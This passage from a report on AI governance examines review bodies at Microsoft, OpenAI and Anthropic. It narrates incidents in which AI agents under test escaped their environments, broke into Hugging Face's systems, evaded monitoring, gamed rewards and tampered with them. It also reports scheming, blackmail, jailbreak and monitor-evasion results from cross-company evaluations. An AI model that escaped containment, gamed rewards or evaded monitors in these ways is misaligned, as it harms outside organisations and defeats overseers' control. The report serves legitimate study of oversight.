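- it could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, for instance by deciding who gets health care first;
- it could cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- it could restrict human rights, as cameras that analyse crowds might restrict the right to assemble.

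Colleagues called Responsible AI Champions help product teams decide whether to report. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes an older version of the procedure, using a face recognition case. The champion gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and checked whether an earlier case had already settled the question. If not, or if the case needed more expertise, the champion took it to Aether's sensitive uses group. Relying on past cases saves time and keeps decisions about similar products consistent, but a mistake in an early case can carry over to later ones.

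The office's Sensitive Uses team now runs the reviews. For difficult cases it can call on a panel of colleagues with expertise in human rights, social science, privacy and security.

Smart Impression, a product Microsoft describes in its 2025 report, went through this process. It uses a language model to draft the "impression" at the end of a radiologist's report, which summarises the important findings for the doctors treating the patient. The product needed review because it used generative AI to support health care decisions. The main risk was that a draft might include a finding the radiologist had not made, or leave out where in the body a finding was. The product team tested each version with automated checks and with practising radiologists.

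The product team made several changes to meet the Sensitive Uses team's requirements. The feature stays off until a radiologist asks for a draft. The radiologist must then review and approve the text before it can enter the patient's record. The product team also gave radiologists a way to report problems and documented the tool's limits.

Microsoft first released the tool to a small group, where more than 100 radiologists used it on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits.

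The sign-off rule constrains the product, but the acceptance rate is weaker evidence of safety, because a hurried radiologist may approve a draft that is wrong. Microsoft says its health care reviews often look for ways to stop users from relying too much on the output, so the reviewers know about this problem. Microsoft calls the conditions "requirements", which suggests that the product team could not simply decline them, but it does not say who would have settled a dispute.

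### What the published numbers count

Microsoft has published a transparency report every year since 2024. The counts below come from its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the 2025 report and the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. The last column covers a separate, more routine check that generative AI products go through before release.

| Period | Sensitive Uses submissions | Generative AI release reviews |
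|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2023 | over 900, of which 300 in 2023 | – |
| 2024 | no count; 77% involved generative AI | over 1,300 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | over 450 | nearly 2,500 |
| Total, 2019 to June 2026 | over 1,900 | – |

The reporting period changed in 2026, so there is no separate figure for the first half of 2025. If the first total runs to the end of 2023, subtraction leaves roughly 550 submissions for the 18 months from January 2024 to June 2025, or about 370 a year. The caseload has therefore probably grown every year since 2023, but more slowly than the number of generative AI releases. This could mean that a fairly stable group of risky products meets the criteria, or that teams have learned to describe their products in ways that avoid the criteria.

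Microsoft now conducts about ten routine reviews per working day. Employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software assigns each product a list of requirements. This process is sensible for a new spreadsheet feature, but few of these reviews can involve much deliberation.

All these figures come from Microsoft and count the cases received. None of the three reports' accounts of the Sensitive Uses programme gives the number of projects that the reviewers refused or substantially changed, so the figures alone can't show whether the reviewers approved everything.

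Outsiders have checked some of Microsoft's work. In early 2025 its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant was certified under an international standard for managing AI after an independent assessment. The certificate covers how the company manages risk in that product, but does not show whether reviewers make the right demands. Microsoft also asked NewsGuard, which rates news sources, to try to produce misleading political images with its Designer program. Of 275 images, 12% were problematic. Microsoft improved the safeguards, ran NewsGuard's prompts again and reported that the share had fallen to 3.6%.

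### Refusals and restrictions

In 2023 Microsoft said it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Restrictions are easier to document than refusals, because customers encounter them. Microsoft sells face recognition and custom synthetic voices only to customers it has approved. Government agencies must meet strict criteria to use the face recognition service, and customers may not use a synthetic voice to impersonate a politician in a misleading way. Aether had advised the company on face recognition, but published accounts do not separate its influence from that of lawyers, executives or public criticism.

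More recently, Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through Sensitive Uses review because it can act on a user's behalf. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's instructions already gave permission, and it refuses to evaluate the performance of individual employees. Anyone with an account can test whether it keeps to these limits.

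The Office of Responsible AI also maintains a list of restricted uses, which Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* distinguishes from sensitive ones. A sensitive use needs extra review, whereas a restricted use is subject to set limits on development or deployment. Under the latest Standard, Microsoft staff may not deploy another company's AI application for a restricted use. Microsoft added some restricted uses to match the European Union's AI Act, which banned practices such as social scoring, the ranking of people by their behaviour. A rule that reflects a statute is harder for management to drop than one based only on company principles, such as Google's pledge on weapons.

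The three Sensitive Uses criteria cover what a system might do to people once someone uses it, so they suit a radiology tool better than a training run. The reviewers also look at some research. For AI in the sciences, including tools that help discover new materials, they usually work out in detail how someone could misuse the results, then design safeguards for both the research and any release. A separate policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. Microsoft published it in February 2025 and has since extended it to the risk of losing control of a model.

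### The layoff of 2023

Microsoft also had an ethics and society team, which it laid off in 2023. WinBuzzer (2023) reports that some former members felt betrayed by the company's leaders, thought their work had not been valued, and worried about what Microsoft's products would do to society. Microsoft replied that it still had other teams and committees advising on responsible AI and was working with researchers around the world.

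Microsoft's reply was accurate but incomplete. Aether and the Office of Responsible AI continued, and Microsoft says its responsible AI community grew from 350 to over 400 people in the second half of 2023. But a larger community does not necessarily do the dismissed team's work, and the reply did not address the former members' doubts about the company's direction. Both accounts may be biased, since the former members had just lost their jobs and Microsoft was defending its reputation.

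The Sensitive Uses process probably outlasted the team because it also gives engineers a known route to release, helps Microsoft comply with new laws and reassures business customers. In the 2025 report, Crampton and her colleague Teresa Hutson write that Microsoft and its customers have both found trustworthy AI to be good for business. These benefits will protect the process in most years, but that protection is weakest when a competitor is about to launch and a delay would be expensive.

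### A safety board for two companies

Microsoft faced that kind of pressure over OpenAI's models, which it had begun to build into its own products. The companies' agreement allowed each to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, so the research partners could compete for the same customers. OpenAI had its own safety committees, but the two companies also created a joint Deployment Safety Board.

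Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies had established its procedures in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them. They jointly set capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or before either company used it in a product. Part of the review was to discover what the model could do. Microsoft said the companies had used this process for several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

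On paper, the joint board was unusually strong. OpenAI's researchers knew the model, and Microsoft's staff knew the products and already had a review process. The board also reviewed new models, whereas Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team looks at particular applications. It is unclear who sat on the board, how it voted, or what would happen if the two companies disagreed.

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings about the joint board. In 2022 Microsoft used its search engine, Bing, to test GPT-4 on users in India without their knowledge. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

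The test does not contradict Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4, because the board could have approved the main release without reviewing an earlier trial. But review should come before any trial on real users. Like Facebook's news feed study, the test was an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part, although in this case a review body already existed and the company bypassed it.

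Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the public launch of the Bing chatbot, pointing out the risks of building it on an unreleased OpenAI model. Microsoft launched it anyway in February 2023, and early users got inaccurate and biased answers.

These reports make OpenAI look like the more careful partner, and it may have been. But OpenAI also had its own chatbot by then, so it would have benefited commercially from a delay to Bing. Microsoft could reasonably have wondered whether OpenAI was objecting for safety reasons or competitive ones. Any review body shared by rivals will have this problem, and the best remedy is probably to agree on the tests and thresholds before anyone knows whose product they will delay. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on thresholds, which makes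 the test in India harder to excuse.

Little public information exists about what happened to the board. A short passage on OpenAI in Microsoft's 2024 report cites each company's own safety policies but does not mention the board. This is only weak evidence that the board had closed, but by then Microsoft was doing a good deal of review by itself. In 2024 its red team tested every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service. When Microsoft wanted to use OpenAI's GPT-4o to give its Copilot assistant a voice, its Sensitive Uses team arranged for internal and external testers to attack both the model and the product. The product team then added a mechanism that blocks Copilot if it starts to imitate someone's voice.

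This kind of review can protect Microsoft's customers, but OpenAI has no formal say in it. If the test in India happened as reported, the joint board had no practical way to stop a partner that already had the model. The companies could have agreed that OpenAI would hand over a new model, or unlock it for use outside the laboratory, only after the board had approved the specific trial.

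## OpenAI and Anthropic: internal committees and the experiments of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also have internal review bodies. Each company has published a safety framework, a set of rules on which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at both companies reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. The companies then published fairly candid accounts of what their staff had missed, so outsiders can compare the rules with what people did.

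### Who decides at OpenAI

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company began to rewrite it in August 2026. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks. Under the framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

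Staff use test results to write a report on what a model can do, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more investigation. If it decides that the model has crossed one, it also considers a report on the safeguards and then makes a recommendation. The group's members work for the managers they advise, and management makes the final decision, as the technology site The Decoder notes.

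OpenAI's board of directors has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced it, one of the four directors who led it was Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose own decisions it would have to examine. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee became independent that September, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter. It oversees safety in both development and deployment, but the specific power OpenAI announced was to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The framework also lets the board reverse management's decisions, so the board could presumably stop a training run if it were informed in time.

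Management can adjust the framework's requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The advisory group also depends on others for its evidence. OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team to identify, forecast and measure dangerous capabilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI dissolved that team in July 2026 and called the move streamlining ahead of a possible stock-market listing. The advisory group now has to get these measurements from someone else.

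In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The company said the older framework was still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic reviews risks mainly at regular intervals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a public Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

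Staff experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The policy has no provision for a disagreement between them.

On paper, these two people can stop a training run as well as a release. But the Risk Report covers models already in use, if only inside the company. A new model could therefore go through most of its training before a report covered its risks, unless the officer intervened earlier.

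The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the directors, normally receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The board and the Trust must approve it themselves only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. This exception is well chosen, because a company racing its competitors will find that argument very tempting.

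Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's consent to the choice of reviewers. Otherwise, outside review is required only if a model can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. The board must consult the trust before approving changes to the policy, but the trust cannot veto them.

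Anthropic gives its staff some means of checking on management. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and anyone can report a breach of the policy anonymously. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns. The DeepMind contract that Sofia Liguori made public, by contrast, included a lifelong ban on disparagement. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible.

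Two of the policy's four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one the automation of research. None is specifically about cyberattacks, which were the problem that summer.

### Tests that no committee approved

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI describes as routine in its technical report. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no release decision brought it before the Safety Advisory Group. As far as the companies' accounts show, no committee had given advance approval for this test or for the tests that went wrong at Anthropic.

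Both frameworks treat tests of dangerous capabilities mainly as a source of evidence for reviewers, not as experiments that may themselves need approval. Yet in these tests the developer deliberately switches off some safeguards to find out what the model can do without them. A university biosafety committee would expect to review a comparable experiment before it began.

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the experiments. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After a more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI took part of its research infrastructure offline and made repairs, then resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. They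 broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance, although the internal team had seen some of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

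The on-call staff's decision in June is understandable, because the agents were being tested on their ability to attack software and signs of an attack were unsurprising. That is a good reason to decide beforehand what would count as going too far and who must stop the test. Responders who have to work this out during the test will be inclined to let it finish.

OpenAI also did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest. According to The Next Web, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the model that escaped had no monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do. The biologists' guidelines of 1976 also gave riskier work more scrutiny, and any such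 system depends on estimating the risk correctly beforehand.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and on 30 July reported three incidents in which an outside tester's environment had internet access by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests, in which the model was deliberately given internet access.

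Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had started a large security drive in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but the drive overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it usually ran only automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards.

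Both companies admitted to organizational failures as well as a technical fault. At OpenAI, information did not reach the people who needed it, and at Anthropic, nobody was adequately overseeing tests run on third-party computers. A review committee could have asked about both problems, but only if it had known the tests were taking place.

### How Anthropic reviews training tasks

Anthropic did have a system for reviewing one kind of experiment, reinforcement learning (RL), before it began. In RL, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when a scoring program marks its attempt as successful. Each task, with its tools and scoring, is called an environment. If a model can fool the scoring, it may learn to cheat, so Anthropic uses automated checks to review environments before and during a training run. People then decide what to do about any that the checks flag.

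By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its review system could vet them. In February it had thrown away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in that period.

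Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, and the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss. This matters for the design of review bodies, because reviewers who can clear a case quickly are under pressure to do so when hundreds more are waiting.

Anthropic also tested what happens without this review by training a model on 80 environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

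This is good evidence that bad training tasks can produce a dangerous model. It's weaker evidence about the summer's incidents, because an ordinary training run contains a much smaller share of bad tasks. Anthropic claims only that flawed environments may have contributed to them.

### The rules that changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

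This rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June. Responders had established that the agents' activity was real, and the new rule would have required them to stop the run without further justification. It is still unclear whether a team will pause an expensive run at three in the morning because of an ambiguous alert.

Anthropic introduced software that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices:

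- confirm that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, and have the model look for ways out under close supervision;
- make sure that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere;
- tell the model explicitly what it may and may not touch;
- monitor the test as it happens, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

In a September follow-up, Anthropic described these as requirements for partners. A tester who follows them has something close to a research protocol, with the experiment's scope and stopping conditions fixed in advance. Anthropic can enforce them by withholding the model.

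None of the new rules gives a committee the power to approve a test. This is sensible for decisions that must be made in minutes, since the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, which met every three months, was too slow even for molecular biologists. But a committee could approve the general conditions, such as which tests may run without safeguards and who may end them. OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations as it develops its new approach, so it could add this kind of approval when it revises its framework.

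### The decisions to stop

Both companies then stopped or delayed a good deal of work. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 and Anthropic's in August and November were the largest either company is known to have made for safety reasons.

| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until each type of work met new security controls |
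| OpenAI, August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident of additional safeguards |
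| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

One of OpenAI's halts followed from a written threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards during development at that level, and the company paused the Astra work that did not meet a tougher security standard. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The framework therefore led OpenAI to stop work on a model before it had done any harm, though OpenAI might have stopped anyway after the events of July.

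The halt delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had strengthened the model's safeguards and limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports.

The late September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that it followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. If that report is right,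 the new safeguards had not solved the problem by then, but OpenAI found it before releasing the model.

It is unclear what part the review bodies played in these events. OpenAI presents the August pauses as company decisions, and its post about them does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. Altman, Pachocki and the safety lead Mia Glaese explained the pauses to the press. Under the framework, management was to decide on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra after a recommendation from the advisory group. After the July attack, OpenAI (2026) announced that the board's committee would oversee the company's investigation.

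Anthropic's post of 31 August likewise attributes its pauses to the company and does not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust. They may well have given advice in private, but the public record shows managers stopping work on their own authority, and those managers could also have decided to continue.

Gizmodo wrote that both companies were mostly "paying lip service" to enforceable rules while they carried on with development. That is a little harsh, since the pauses delayed important training runs and OpenAI says they came at great cost. But Gizmodo is right that development continued. OpenAI released its most capable model yet within weeks of its August pause.

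### Anthropic's delay in November

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of making a language model. Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026) reports that he called the delay precautionary and said it did not follow any particular incident. He added that it could last longer if work on safeguards went slowly.

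According to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic also postponed some model launches and the full internal deployment of an advanced model, so that it could test the model further and improve monitoring. It continued research on a smaller scale and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow.

Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. This comes close to review before internal deployment, which neither company's framework clearly provides for. Its effect will depend on what Anthropic does in those two weeks and whether anyone is allowed to extend the wait if the results are worrying. Amodei also proposed a legally required pause of 60 to 90 days, which suggests he doesn't think 14 days is enough.

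### The pledge to pause alone

Anthropic had no obligation to delay its training run. Until February 2026, its policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that Anthropic had hoped for.

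The fuller argument, still in the policy, is about collective action. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

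The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them before it goes ahead. Neither commitment applies when a competitor is close and lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

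Critics answer that a promise to pause matters most when competitors press on, which is when the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause. They argue that a pause left to the company's discretion is not a commitment. Another danger is that each developer will cite the others as a reason to continue, especially since OpenAI's framework has its own exception for a rival's risky release. Anthropic would reply that a promise it could not keep in a crisis was worth little anyway, and that it is better to admit this early.

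The events of 2026 support both sides to some extent. Anthropic paused training environments in the summer and pre-training in the autumn although no policy forced it to, so its managers evidently use their discretion. The delay in November suggests that a short pause by one company need not be ruinous. Anthropic had recently listed on the stock market, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that its shares rose 8% around the announcement. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and the delay was only six weeks, whereas the old pledge could have required an open-ended halt. A longer pause, with a rival about to overtake, would be a much better test of whether discretion is enough.

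### Safety cases for training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a firmer condition, that frontier training should continue only if there is a safety case for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer states a claim, breaks it into parts and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see which piece of evidence the whole argument depends on.

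The main claim of a safety case for a training run might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the company before the run ends. The developer would then have to show that the training environment is isolated, that monitors would detect an escape, and that somebody would act on the alarm in time. A safety case could have helped OpenAI, which by 5 July had evidence against all three of these supporting claims. Before the evaluations restarted two days later, anyone responsible for maintaining the safety case would have had to explain what had changed.

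A safety case is harder to make for training than for a finished product. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and its abilities may change during training. The developer would probably need to make a new case whenever the model became significantly more capable. A case based on the model's inability to do harm would stop being valid sooner than one based on containment, as OpenAI learned when it underestimated its research prototype.

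Somebody must also judge the case. If the Safety Advisory Group only advised on it and management decided, OpenAI's documentation would improve but the same people would still be in charge. Anthropic's policy already calls for strong arguments instead of fixed lists of safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. The company concludes that third parties should probably judge whether every frontier developer's arguments are adequate, and suggests that independent auditors or standards bodies could do so by voluntary agreement in the meantime.

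## Rival and outside evaluators inside the laboratories

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. After the incidents of 2026, they promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. A competitor knows how to test a model but may profit from a bad result. An independent evaluator has less reason to be unfair, but the company decides what that evaluator can see and may want a say in what is published.

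### The exchange of 2025

Each company accessed the other's models through an API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model. Both relaxed some safety filters that operate outside the model, because they would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The researchers wanted to know what harmful things a model might attempt if it had the chance. In the most labour-intensive test, one Claude model invented situations and played the user, and another scored the conversations, nearly always with the tested model's identity hidden. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

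None of the models from either company was severely misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, especially when a simulated user wanted help with something harmful. If the opening instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed advice on making drugs or planning attacks on sporting events, usually after a simple request. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, at times even agreeing with apparent delusions. But in a fictional scenario designed to tempt models into blackmail, o3 resorted to it 9% of the time, compared with 1% for o4-mini.

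OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models in four areas:

- Conflicting instructions. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret while a user tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores.
- Jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording that get a model to answer a forbidden request. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI attributed most of the gap to its automatic grader, which had marked some tactful refusals as failures.
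- Invented facts. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up.
- Scheming, roughly the use of deception to reach a goal. The lowest rates were for o3 and Sonnet 4. Opus 4 did worse with its step-by-step reasoning switched on than with it off.

Neither company seems to have used the exercise to disparage a competitor. Each published results in which the other's models beat its own, and they exchanged findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings. But little was at stake. Customers had been using these models for some time, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the results came out, so a bad result could embarrass a company but could not delay a launch.

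Both companies also warned against precise comparisons, because neither knew the other's models as well as its own. Anthropic gave the models tools through a text-only method it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. Another test measured whether a model could complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns. A competitor can therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is if its test setup doesn't suit that model.

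The exercise did not cover unreleased models, plans for training runs or how either company used its models internally. A repeat on the same terms in 2026 would have missed the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also could not run tests that required a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools did not work well with that model.

OpenAI hoped the exercise would become an example for the industry and thought standard testing software would make it easier to repeat. Bowman and colleagues were glad to have taken part but expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because each took so much organising. They thought developers could reach more people by publishing their tests for anyone to use.

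Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said the revocation had nothing to do with the tests. A reviewer who is also a customer and a competitor can lose access for reasons unrelated to the review.

### A second exchange, and Musk's proposal

The companies later came close to repeating the exchange. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, gives the reported terms as a legally binding agreement, API access to each other's commercial models, and a promise not to retain each other's data. As before, the tests would have covered only models already on sale.

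News reports disagree about what happened next. In September 2026, Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described the talks as still under way, but Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. These reports followed The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, which appears to date the talks to before that summer's incidents. That timing fits Ehsan's version better, though he writes for an investors' website and neither company seems to have confirmed his account. There is no public sign of a second exchange.

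After Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower development, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to the law firm Fladgate's monthly *AI Round-Up* (2026). Testing before release would fix one weakness of the 2025 exercise, because a serious fault could still delay the model. A competitor's approval would also be more convincing than that of a consultant paid by the developer.

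But the tester would learn what a rival was about to sell and could gain from delaying it, as OpenAI could have gained from a delay to Bing. Agreeing on the tests beforehand would help here too, as would a deadline for objections. Musk's proposal would also do little about harm during training or internal use, because both come before release.

### What the companies promised evaluators

Independent evaluators had worked with developers for years before anyone proposed embedding them. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

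The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had all three problems at first. Researchers from two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

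In September 2026 Amodei promised evaluators a lasting place inside Anthropic, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic described access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators would be able to watch training, talk to staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An evaluator already inside OpenAI might have connected the messages its agents exchanged in May with the security alerts in July, which the company's leaders failed to do.

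### Accenture's other business

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture was already a commercial partner, and the two companies run a joint business group under an agreement they announced in December 2025.

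In an open letter in September, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Accenture would probably fail the first condition while the partnership lasts.

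The objection is serious because Accenture would risk more than the evaluation fee if it published something that damaged Anthropic's sales. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. He is right, and Accenture has a reputation to protect. But accounting firms with both audit and consulting clients have had the same incentive, and they have not always resisted the conflict of interest. The case for Accenture is mostly practical, because the specialist evaluators are small and a consulting firm can supply many people quickly.

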